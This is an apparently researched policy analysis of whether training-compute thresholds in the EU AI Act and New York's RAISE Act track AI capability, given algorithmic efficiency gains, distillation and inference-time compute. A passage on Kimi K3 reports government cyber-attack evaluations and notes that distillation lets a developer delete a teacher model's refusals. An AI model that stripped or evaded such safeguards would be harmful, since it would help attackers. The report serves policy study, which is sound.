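A model's capability can be estimated as k ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is the benefit of adding more of it, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the different sizes within each generation in the same way. The average k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so training efficiency rose by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

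This result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only 12 models. If extra compute does little for capability, better methods must explain more of the observed progress. The estimated gain is 4 times a year using the Llama 2 models and 20 times a year using the Llama 3.1 models. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50.

### Catching up with an existing capability

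Someone worried about the spread of a dangerous ability may care less about average progress than about how little compute a second developer needs to match the first. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures this by combining Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of 5, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and drew a line through them.

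The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year, and an average that gave more weight to scores with more data fell by a factor of 57. Individual lines fell by factors of about 2 to about 30,000 a year. Scher explains that some extreme values arise because the first model to reach a score used a lot of compute for it, rather than because AI methods improved that quickly. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in his data to score 45, but about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with roughly a tenth of the compute.

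Rohin Shah, a co-author of the December 2025 paper, objected in the comments that the results varied too widely to be reliable and depended mainly on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher removed both models, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the second objection. He still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. But he agreed that 3 times a year was too low an estimate for catching up. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

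DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Scher predicted that a year later the least training compute needed to score 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and Shah predicted 3 × 10^23. It is unclear whose prediction was closer, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the index and a score of 65 no longer means the same thing.

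Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the 2024 study, reviews these estimates and gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and suspects that much of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms. He also points out that the 2024 study falsely assumed all developers' methods were equally good in any given year, which could seriously bias its result.

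### Gains that depend on scale

All of these estimates describe progress with a single number, which assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and of the LSTM, the design it replaced. They then removed later improvements from the transformer one at a time.

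Most improvements saved less than half of the compute, and together they raised efficiency less than tenfold. The benefit of switching from the LSTM to the transformer, however, grew with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high loss, which small models can reach, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute. Extending the two architectures' curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from an early transformer alone.

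Adding the other improvements, Gundlach and colleagues arrive at a total gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1 times a year. Two changes, the transformer and a better way to divide compute between parameters and data, account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. For a developer with very little compute, the total gain over the same period was under 100 times.

The result depends heavily on extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended its curve across several orders of magnitude of compute, so a small error in the slope would change the total greatly. They also relied on other people's estimates for some improvements, did no experiments on data quality, and covered innovations only through 2023.

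*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, but suggests this may be because developers were building ever larger models and looked for methods that work best at that scale. If so, a developer with limited compute might find methods that help small models more, and the past pattern would not ensure that a compute threshold stays reliable.

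### How far a capability can drift

Suppose a model first reaches some capability with 10^25 FLOP of training compute. If efficiency improves by a constant factor k each year, training a model with the same capability t years later takes 10^25 / k^t FLOP. If k is 3, the compute needed falls by a factor of 27 in three years, to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If k is 6, it falls by a factor of 216, to 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

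| Estimate | Gain per year | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after three years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 37 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 10^24 | 10^22 | 12 months |
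| Scher, median | 16 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average, rounded up | 60 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 7 months |

After three years, the highest and lowest rates in the table give compute estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20,000. The last row is also hard to believe. A single A100 chip at peak speed could perform 4.6 × 10^19 operations in about 41 hours, so by this estimate one chip could train in two days a model as capable as one that had needed thousands of chips three years earlier. Scher's figure describes two years in which developers adopted reasoning training and learned from each other's models, and he does not claim that the same rate will continue for years.

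Gundlach's results give a more specific reason to expect the drift to slow. If good methods save the most in large training runs, they save less as the required compute falls. A gain measured at 10^25 FLOP may then be smaller at 10^22 FLOP, and the lower entries in the table would overstate what small developers can do.

Secrecy could also slow the weakening of the link between compute and capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders, notes that a leading company may keep its best methods and data to itself. Smaller developers would then progress more slowly, but they would still catch up eventually as long as the field shared some progress. Published methods and open-weight models have the opposite effect, since everyone can use them immediately.

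The recent estimates may not hold for every capability, because they use average scores on benchmarks that lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A newer model that matches an older model's average may still be worse or better than it at virology. Scher also scored reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the apparent saving in training compute comes from using more compute when the model is run.

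It is much clearer that the compute needed for a given capability is falling than how fast it is falling. At any of the rates in the table, a capability that first requires slightly more compute than the EU threshold will require less than the threshold within months. Any estimate of how much less it will require in 2029 is close to guesswork.

### A four-cell test

The table below checks the threshold by sorting models by whether their training used more than 10^25 FLOP and whether they are at least as capable as GPT-4, which was the leading model when EU negotiators chose that number. It uses the Artificial Analysis index to compare capability, and GPT-4 scores 21.5 on that index. The Epoch Capabilities Index would suit this comparison, but Scher's data pair Epoch's compute estimates with Artificial Analysis scores.

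| | Below GPT-4's score | GPT-4's score or higher |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | False positives: none among these models | GPT-4 (outside estimates); Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 (calculated from Meta's figures); Grok 4, roughly 4 × 10^26 (inferred from Scher's results) |
| 10^25 FLOP or less | GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23, and Falcon 180B, about 4 × 10^24 (both calculated from developers' figures) | False negatives: DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10^24 (part calculated, part estimated); gpt-oss-120b, about 5 × 10^24 (inferred from Scher's results); DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 3.8 × 10^24 (Epoch estimate) |

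All three false negatives are open-weight models from 2025. Scher's tables give dates instead of names, but the dates identify the models fairly well. The first model in his data to score 40 appeared on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Among models with reasonably reliable compute estimates, the first to score 60 appeared on 5 August 2025, the day OpenAI released gpt-oss. That model's compute can be calculated from the slope of the line connecting it to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

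Llama 3.1 405B scored between 25 and 30, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released 14 months later, scored 65.9 with a tenth of the training compute. The EU threshold covers the Llama model but not the more capable DeepSeek model. Training compute is therefore a poor way to rank models released that far apart.

The scores are inexact because Artificial Analysis only estimated them for some older models. Its index also includes tasks, such as using software tools, that few developers trained for in 2023, which makes GPT-4 look weaker than it did to its users. The compute figures mostly leave out compute used for post-training and for generating private synthetic data, which the European Commission would count. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would need another 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP of such work to cross the threshold. That is more than its entire estimated training compute, so it is probably below the threshold, as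 the table shows. The same test would work for open-weight models from 2026 if their developers publish active parameter and training token counts, and if old and new models have scores on the same version of an index.

The false-positive cell is empty when GPT-4 is the standard for capability, because even models with a reputation for wasting compute, such as Llama 3.1 405B, did better than GPT-4. But the AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones, which are now far beyond GPT-4. By the standard of late 2025, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B would be false positives. Efficiency gains therefore produce both false positives and false negatives.

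### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the language model developer Cohere, made the best-known argument along these lines in July 2024. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), she concludes that such thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", mainly because the relationship between compute and performance changes too fast for a fixed number to keep up.

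Hooker's evidence comes largely from a public leaderboard of open models. Over two years, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored lower than the best model below that size. Llama 3 8B outscored Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outscored BLOOM 176B, though each smaller model has less than a twentieth of the larger one's parameters. Hooker attributes this to better data, which lets developers train on less of it, and to improvements after pre-training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions.

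She adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can say whether 10^25 is the right threshold. Some harms also grow with scale far below any threshold, since larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data. A law that focuses on the largest models may therefore miss harm that smaller ones already cause.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version for policymakers, contrasts compute thresholds with those in medicine and aviation, such as the birth weight below which a baby counts as at risk. Researchers have established a direct link between the measure and the harm in those fields, but not for training compute. Cohere has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI developers, but that doesn't affect the leaderboard results.

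The leaderboard examples are weaker evidence against a compute threshold than they appear, because they compare parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of text can still use a lot of compute. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute.

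Both models also fall below 10^25 FLOP, so the EU threshold treats them alike. The stronger model in each of Hooker's pairs is the newer one, so her examples show how quickly methods improve, which the efficiency estimates confirm. A threshold would be useless for finding the most capable models if a small training run could beat the best large run of the same year, but her examples don't show that this can happen.

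### Why the first models still cross the threshold

Defenders of compute thresholds answer that efficiency gains also help the largest developers. A company that learns to do more with each operation can build the same model for less, or spend as much or more on a better one. The leading companies have mostly done the latter. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article the AI newsletter Transformer published after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, points out that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Regulators can therefore use a threshold to identify and test the models in which a new danger is likely to appear first.

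Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown by 4.1 times a year. If efficiency also improves by 3 times a year, effective compute grows by about 12 times a year. A leading developer that starts at 10^25 FLOP and follows the trend in compute growth uses almost 7 × 10^26 FLOP after three years, about 70 times the threshold. A smaller developer limited to 10^24 FLOP needs about 25 months of efficiency gains to match the leader's original capability, and by then the leader has more capable models.

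Gains that depend on scale strengthen this argument, because they most benefit the developers with the most compute. The compute needed to discover new methods also strengthens it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites a review that found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A small laboratory might therefore have the right idea but lack the compute to confirm that it works.

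The pattern is a business strategy, though, and companies can change it. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over about a year without much growth in training compute, and OpenAI's GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the compute. This weakens the claim that the most capable model is always the one trained with the most compute. It weakens the case for the threshold less, because that case only requires that the first model to reach a new capability use more than 10^25 FLOP. Leading companies could train with considerably less compute and still exceed the threshold. The case would fail if the first model to reach a new dangerous capability were small or specialised, and the efficiency estimates don't rule that out.

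### Early warning and later control

Scher's data allow a rough test of both arguments. Grok 4, in July 2025, was the first model with a compute estimate in his data to score 65. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which anyone could download, matched that score 82 days later with about a hundredth of the compute. The real delay may have been closer to nine months, because Scher's price data, which include more closed models, contain one dated December 2024 with the same score. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered Grok 4 but not DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

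For early warning, the reinvestment argument is stronger. A regulator who wants to know when a model can first help a novice make a weapon should examine the largest training runs, and a compute threshold identifies them before training ends. Efficiency gains do little to undermine this approach as long as the leading developers keep spending on compute.

Hooker's argument is stronger if the aim is to control a capability that already exists. Once tests show that a model above the threshold is dangerous, other developers may soon match it with too little compute to reach the threshold. The law would then impose safeguards on the first company while a less careful one released an equally dangerous model without any. Early warning still gives hospitals, software companies and governments a few months to prepare, but the threshold can't be used to decide who must apply safeguards after that.

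A third aim is to spare developers whose models pose little danger, and a fixed threshold does this less well each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of them will be well behind the leaders. How much that matters depends on what the law requires of developers above the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts some false positives under a duty to register models, because the government learns much more about the most advanced ones. But it calls for carefully weighing costs and benefits before a law restricts how companies may release their models.

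## Models trained on the outputs of larger models

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability over months and years. A developer with access to a stronger model can reduce it much faster by distillation, which means training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can acquire abilities that took far more compute to create than its own training used, and its training-compute total may leave out most of that compute.

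### How distillation works

A developer usually goes through four steps:

1. It collects a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. It runs the teacher on each prompt, often several times.
3. It discards answers that are wrong or unreadable.
4. It trains the student on the rest, adjusting the parameters to raise the probability of each token in the teacher's answers.

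The teacher's answers may include the reasoning steps it wrote before its conclusion. The student then trains on the method as well as the result.

A developer that has the teacher's parameters can also use its probabilities. At each position in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token i a probability p(i), and the student gives it a probability q(i). Training reduces the sum

−Σ p(i) × log q(i)

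which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. If the teacher gives 70% to "car" and 25% to "vehicle", the student is trained to treat "vehicle" as a reasonable alternative, which a text containing only "car" would not show. Companies that sell access to closed models generally return text and few or no probabilities, so their rivals have to work from written answers.

Distillation takes little compute because the teacher's developer has already used the compute needed to find good answers. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail at a problem many times before it produces a good answer, and a simple reward shows only whether the final answer was right. A student trains only on the successful attempts, and every token in them corrects its predictions.

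### DeepSeek's six distilled models

DeepSeek released six distilled models in January 2025 with its reasoning model, R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company generated about 600,000 reasoning examples with an intermediate version of R1, keeping only correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. The full set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek then trained six existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on this set, going through it two or three times.

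The table gives each model's compute for three passes, calculated from its size, and its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high-school students.

| Starting model | Distillation compute (FLOP) | AIME 2024 score after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.2 × 10^20 | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.4 × 10^20 | 55.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 × 10^20 | 50.4% |
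| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1 × 10^21 | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.5 × 10^21 | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 5.4 × 10^21 | 70.0% |

R1 itself scored 79.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3%, less than a third of the smallest student's result. The students also did better than the ordinary versions of the same models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the distilled version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 65.2%, while Meta had reported 50.5% for the ordinary version. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the two largest students outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and coding.

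To test whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, with 512 attempted answers per step. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model. The scores were 40.2% and 57.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 55.0% and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond.

At 40% utilisation, distilling the 32-billion-parameter model would take about 1,700 H100-hours, which would cost about $3,500 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek lists 147,000 chip-hours for R1's post-training, including 5,000 for creating the examples, and another 2.664 million for pre-training DeepSeek-V3. The distillation would therefore take roughly 1/1,600 of the chip time used to produce R1, the teacher model.

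These results cover mathematics, coding and science, so they are weak evidence of general knowledge or practical skills. AIME has only 30 problems a year, although DeepSeek averaged the results of 64 attempts at each. It removed training text that overlapped with test questions, but acknowledges that its filter could not catch paraphrases. The low compute figure for distillation also excludes the student models' pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training Qwen2.5-14B took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1,500 times the compute DeepSeek used to distil R1 into it.

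### What a student may not inherit

A model trained on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation, can copy only what appears in the answers its developer collects. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports their results and suggests that distillation may explain them.

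One test measured how far a model could exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

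Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so Fable's answers would contain few examples of such work. The Decoder argues that this could be why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly at building exploits. The institutes tested the American models with their filters off, which revealed abilities that Moonshot could hardly have copied through the public service.

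The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the accusation is unconfirmed and other causes would produce the same pattern. GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, did worse than Kimi K3 on both tests, and Epoch AI finds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. A convincing test would be to train the same model on a teacher's answers with and without the cyberattack examples. If the explanation is right, filters on a closed model limit what rivals can copy as well as what users can do. Filters on an open-weight teacher don't provide this protection, because anyone can run the model without them.

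A distilled model may not inherit the larger model's safeguards either. Kimi K3 helped with both exploits and attacks without refusing. A developer who distils a cautious model can delete its refusals from the training examples.

### Whose compute to count

The European Commission excludes the teacher's training compute from the student's total but counts the compute used to generate private training examples. Generating the examples for the distilled Qwen2.5-14B took DeepSeek 5,000 chip-hours, which is at most about 2 × 10^22 FLOP at the 16-bit peak, or around 1% of the model's pre-training compute. The model's total therefore stays at about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the EU threshold.

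Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would fix the omission but create a worse problem. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the 14-billion-parameter student's total would rise to 5.6 × 10^24, still below the threshold. But any student of GPT-4, which Epoch puts at 2.1 × 10^25, would exceed it, even a billion-parameter model that could barely hold a conversation. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would not work either, because a teacher can have any number of students and each one's share would shrink whenever someone trained another.

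The developer may not know how much compute was used to train the larger model. Epoch's table has no compute estimate for most recent closed models, and Epoch marks its estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, as speculative. A company that copied a rival's model without permission would also be unlikely to tell a regulator.

Some distillation is accidental. DeepSeek says it pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but found that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Its base model may therefore have absorbed some of their knowledge indirectly. DeepSeek built R1 on that base model and trained the six students on R1's answers, so tracing all the compute behind a student would require information that DeepSeek itself doesn't have. Erben and colleagues list data generated by other AI systems among the reasons pre-training compute now tracks capability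 less closely.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, conclude that distillation, fine-tuning and specialised smaller models may quickly make compute a poor proxy for risk. They ask the AI Office to reconsider its use of thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have an interest in the outcome, were among the organisations that supported the project. Still, DeepSeek's results bear out the point about distillation.

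### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislators tried another solution in the original RAISE Act. Besides frontier models above the act's compute and cost thresholds, it covered any model that a developer distilled from one of them, if the compute cost exceeded $5 million.

The bill was unclear about which cost had to exceed $5 million. Alston Privacy, a law firm's site, interprets it as the cost of the distillation itself. The clause would then have covered almost no models like DeepSeek's students, since distilling the largest of them would cost about $7,600 at $2 per chip-hour. But the bill referred to the compute cost "for such model", which could include the student's pre-training. In that case, a student with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would have qualified, at about $9 million, while Qwen2.5-14B, at about $2 million, would not.

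The teacher also had to be a frontier model. Training R1 took about 4% of the required 10^26 operations, so the clause would not have covered its students, however much they cost to train. The law's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, which would have excluded a small company that copied a leading model. In practice, the clause would mainly have covered the smaller versions that large companies make of their own models.

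Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments removed both the distillation clause and the cost condition. Developers must count the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications towards the remaining threshold of 10^26 operations. Training on a larger model's answers therefore still counts, but for DeepSeek's largest student model this training took 5.4 × 10^21 operations, about 1/18,000 of the threshold.

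### Whether the teacher is always classified first

A defender of compute thresholds can reply that distillation only spreads abilities a larger model already had. If the teacher crossed the threshold, the regulator has had a chance to examine it and knows roughly what its students might do. DeepSeek's results fit this argument, since none of the six students matched R1 on AIME. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to identify the most advanced models, not to track a particular level of capability as it spreads, and distillation interferes little with that use.

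The reply assumes that the teacher is above the threshold, but R1 was below it. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which came out first, so a regulator examining o1 might still have had some warning. But OpenAI has not disclosed o1's training compute, so outsiders cannot confirm that o1 was above the threshold either. A student's developer can also train it further by reinforcement learning or combine answers from several teachers, in which case the student's abilities may exceed those of any one teacher.

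The EU's rules are harder to apply when the teacher is never sold. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, uses it only to generate training examples, and sells a student that falls below the EU threshold at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to generate those examples. Since the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market, it is unclear whether the Commission could treat the teacher as having systemic risk. California and New York define a frontier developer by what it has trained, so they would cover the company if the teacher exceeded their higher threshold. According to Cooley, both states also require large frontier developers to send the regulator regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

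Even when the regulator examines the larger model first, the duties to test and secure that model do not extend to a smaller model trained on its outputs. The value of examining the larger model early depends on how long others take to match its capabilities.

### How much time a regulator has

Measurements of open-weight models give an estimate of how long catching up takes. The estimate covers every way of catching up, including distillation, better methods and more compute, so it cannot show how much distillation contributes.

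Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and measured the lag from the latest date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag was six months when the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the older model's. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had found an average of three months.

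Several of these models are below the EU threshold. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 scored 148, about the same as xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch points out that leading companies do not always release their best models, and that developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate.

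AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier at attacking computer networks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In the 32-step network attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026, so it isn't clear that the gap is still narrowing.

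AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large advances of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The results also do not apply to other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

Four to seven months is enough to test a new model, warn the organisations most exposed and repair some of the weaknesses it can exploit. If the developer notifies the regulator before a training run of two to four months, the regulator gets that much extra time to prepare, though it can't test the model until training ends. Most legislation takes longer. New York's RAISE Act, for example, takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it. A regulator that wants safeguards on a follower needs the power to act before the follower is released, because neither the developer nor the regulator can recall the parameters once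 people have downloaded them.

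## Capability added by computing at the time of use

Better methods and distillation let a developer train a capable model with less compute. Users can also get better results from a finished model by using more computation on each task. The model's parameters and training-compute total stay the same however much computation they use.

### Ways to spend more on an answer

Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so a 500-token answer takes about 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP, or 41 times as much. The extra reasoning helps because the model can divide a problem into steps, find mistakes and try another approach.

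A user can also run the model many times and keep the best answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a 99.3% chance in 500. The user still has to recognise the correct answer. Automatic tests can do this for a computer program, but there may be no easy way to test a laboratory protocol.

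The model can revise its previous attempt instead of starting afresh. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell et al., 2024) found that revision worked best on easy mathematics problems, while hard ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Adjusting the mixture to the difficulty outperformed simple repeated attempts with as little as a quarter of the compute.

Some programs use a model to guide a search. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program rated 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055 when it did not. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s, so searching raised the program from a professional's level to one far beyond any human's.

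An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools such as a web browser, and stores its notes between calls. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which the model played a maze game with guards and could run its own code. The model wrote a program to find paths, then added others for combat and for predicting patrol movements.

### Where training ends and use begins

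Reasoning models depend on compute used both in training and at the time of use. After pre-training, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make long reasoning productive, and the compute used to generate text in this phase counts towards training compute. The same kind of calculation does not count towards that total when a customer later pays for an hour of reasoning.

In 2024, OpenAI published a chart showing that its first reasoning model, o1, improved with more compute for reinforcement learning and for inference. By Ord's calculation, which Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reviews, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on the AIME mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold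 increase to match the gain from inference. Epoch AI considers the evidence thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axes and training methods have probably improved since then.

Ord and Epoch AI agree, however, that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting a model make good use of longer outputs. A developer may therefore add little to the training-compute total yet enable large gains that appear when customers use the model.

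### The first estimates of the exchange

If extra inference can replace some training, a regulator needs to know how much training it can replace. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) examined five techniques and estimated how much more inference compute would keep performance constant with less training.

| Type of task | Increase in inference compute | Reduction in training compute |
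|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, except those that need specific facts or very particular skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or can be split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with solutions that are cheap to check and many attempts at low cost | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Villalobos and Atkinson observed the largest trade-off between training and inference compute only in programming problems and formal mathematical proofs. When answers were hard to check, repeated attempts could make up for at most a tenfold difference in training compute, and this took about 28 times more inference compute. Combining techniques usually gave less than the sum of their separate benefits, because several of them help in the same way. They expected combinations to save a factor of 100 to 1,000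 at most.

Snell and colleagues asked a different question: with a fixed budget for training and use together, is it better to train a larger model or to let a small one work longer? They compared a small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters, both trained on the same amount of data. Training takes three times as many operations per token as use, so the small model can spend k times as much on each question for the same total, where

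k = M + 3 × (T/G) × (M − 1)

M is the ratio of the models' sizes, T is the number of training tokens, and G is the number of tokens that the model would normally generate over its lifetime. With M at 14, their three cases give:

- G at 0.16 times T, k = 258
- G at 0.79 times T, k = 63
- G at 22 times T, k = 16.

The small model generally did better than the larger one on easy and medium problems if people used it lightly. The larger model was usually better on the hardest problems or under heavy use.

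The small model is poor value for a company with millions of customers, but this would not deter someone who needs only a few answers. Task difficulty is a firmer limit, because more attempts help little if the model almost never finds a correct answer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) supports this with a mathematical model in which a second AI model scores the attempts. In it, the advantage of more attempts over more training shrinks as the task gets harder, and it depends on accurate scoring.

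### Results from 2025 and 2026

Looking things up can make up for some of the factual knowledge a model lacks. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) tested models that could retrieve passages from their own pre-training data while answering questions. Retrieval combined with other techniques, including repeated answers, improved results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects. Achieving the same improvement through training would have taken at least 11 times more compute. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had already trained on an unusually large amount of text for its size, retrieval with a second step to rank the passages had the same effect as 3.56 times more training compute.

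*Scale or Reason?* (2025) is less favourable to long reasoning. It compares ordinary models with models trained on examples of reasoning. To reach a similar score on general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters needed a fifth of the training compute of a reasoning model with 3 billion. This figure apparently excludes pre-training, since the larger model would have taken more compute to pre-train on the same data. The reasoning models' answers were also 7 to 15 times as long as those of ordinary models of the same size. The reasoning models were most competitive on open-ended problems.

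*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), which Ruiloba Portilla wrote during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most direct test of what this means for thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by estimated training compute and plotted their best scores against the number of tokens they generated. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the science test, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. The article gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range for ordinary language tasks. The increase in operations is probably smaller still, because a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and so uses fewer operations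 per token.

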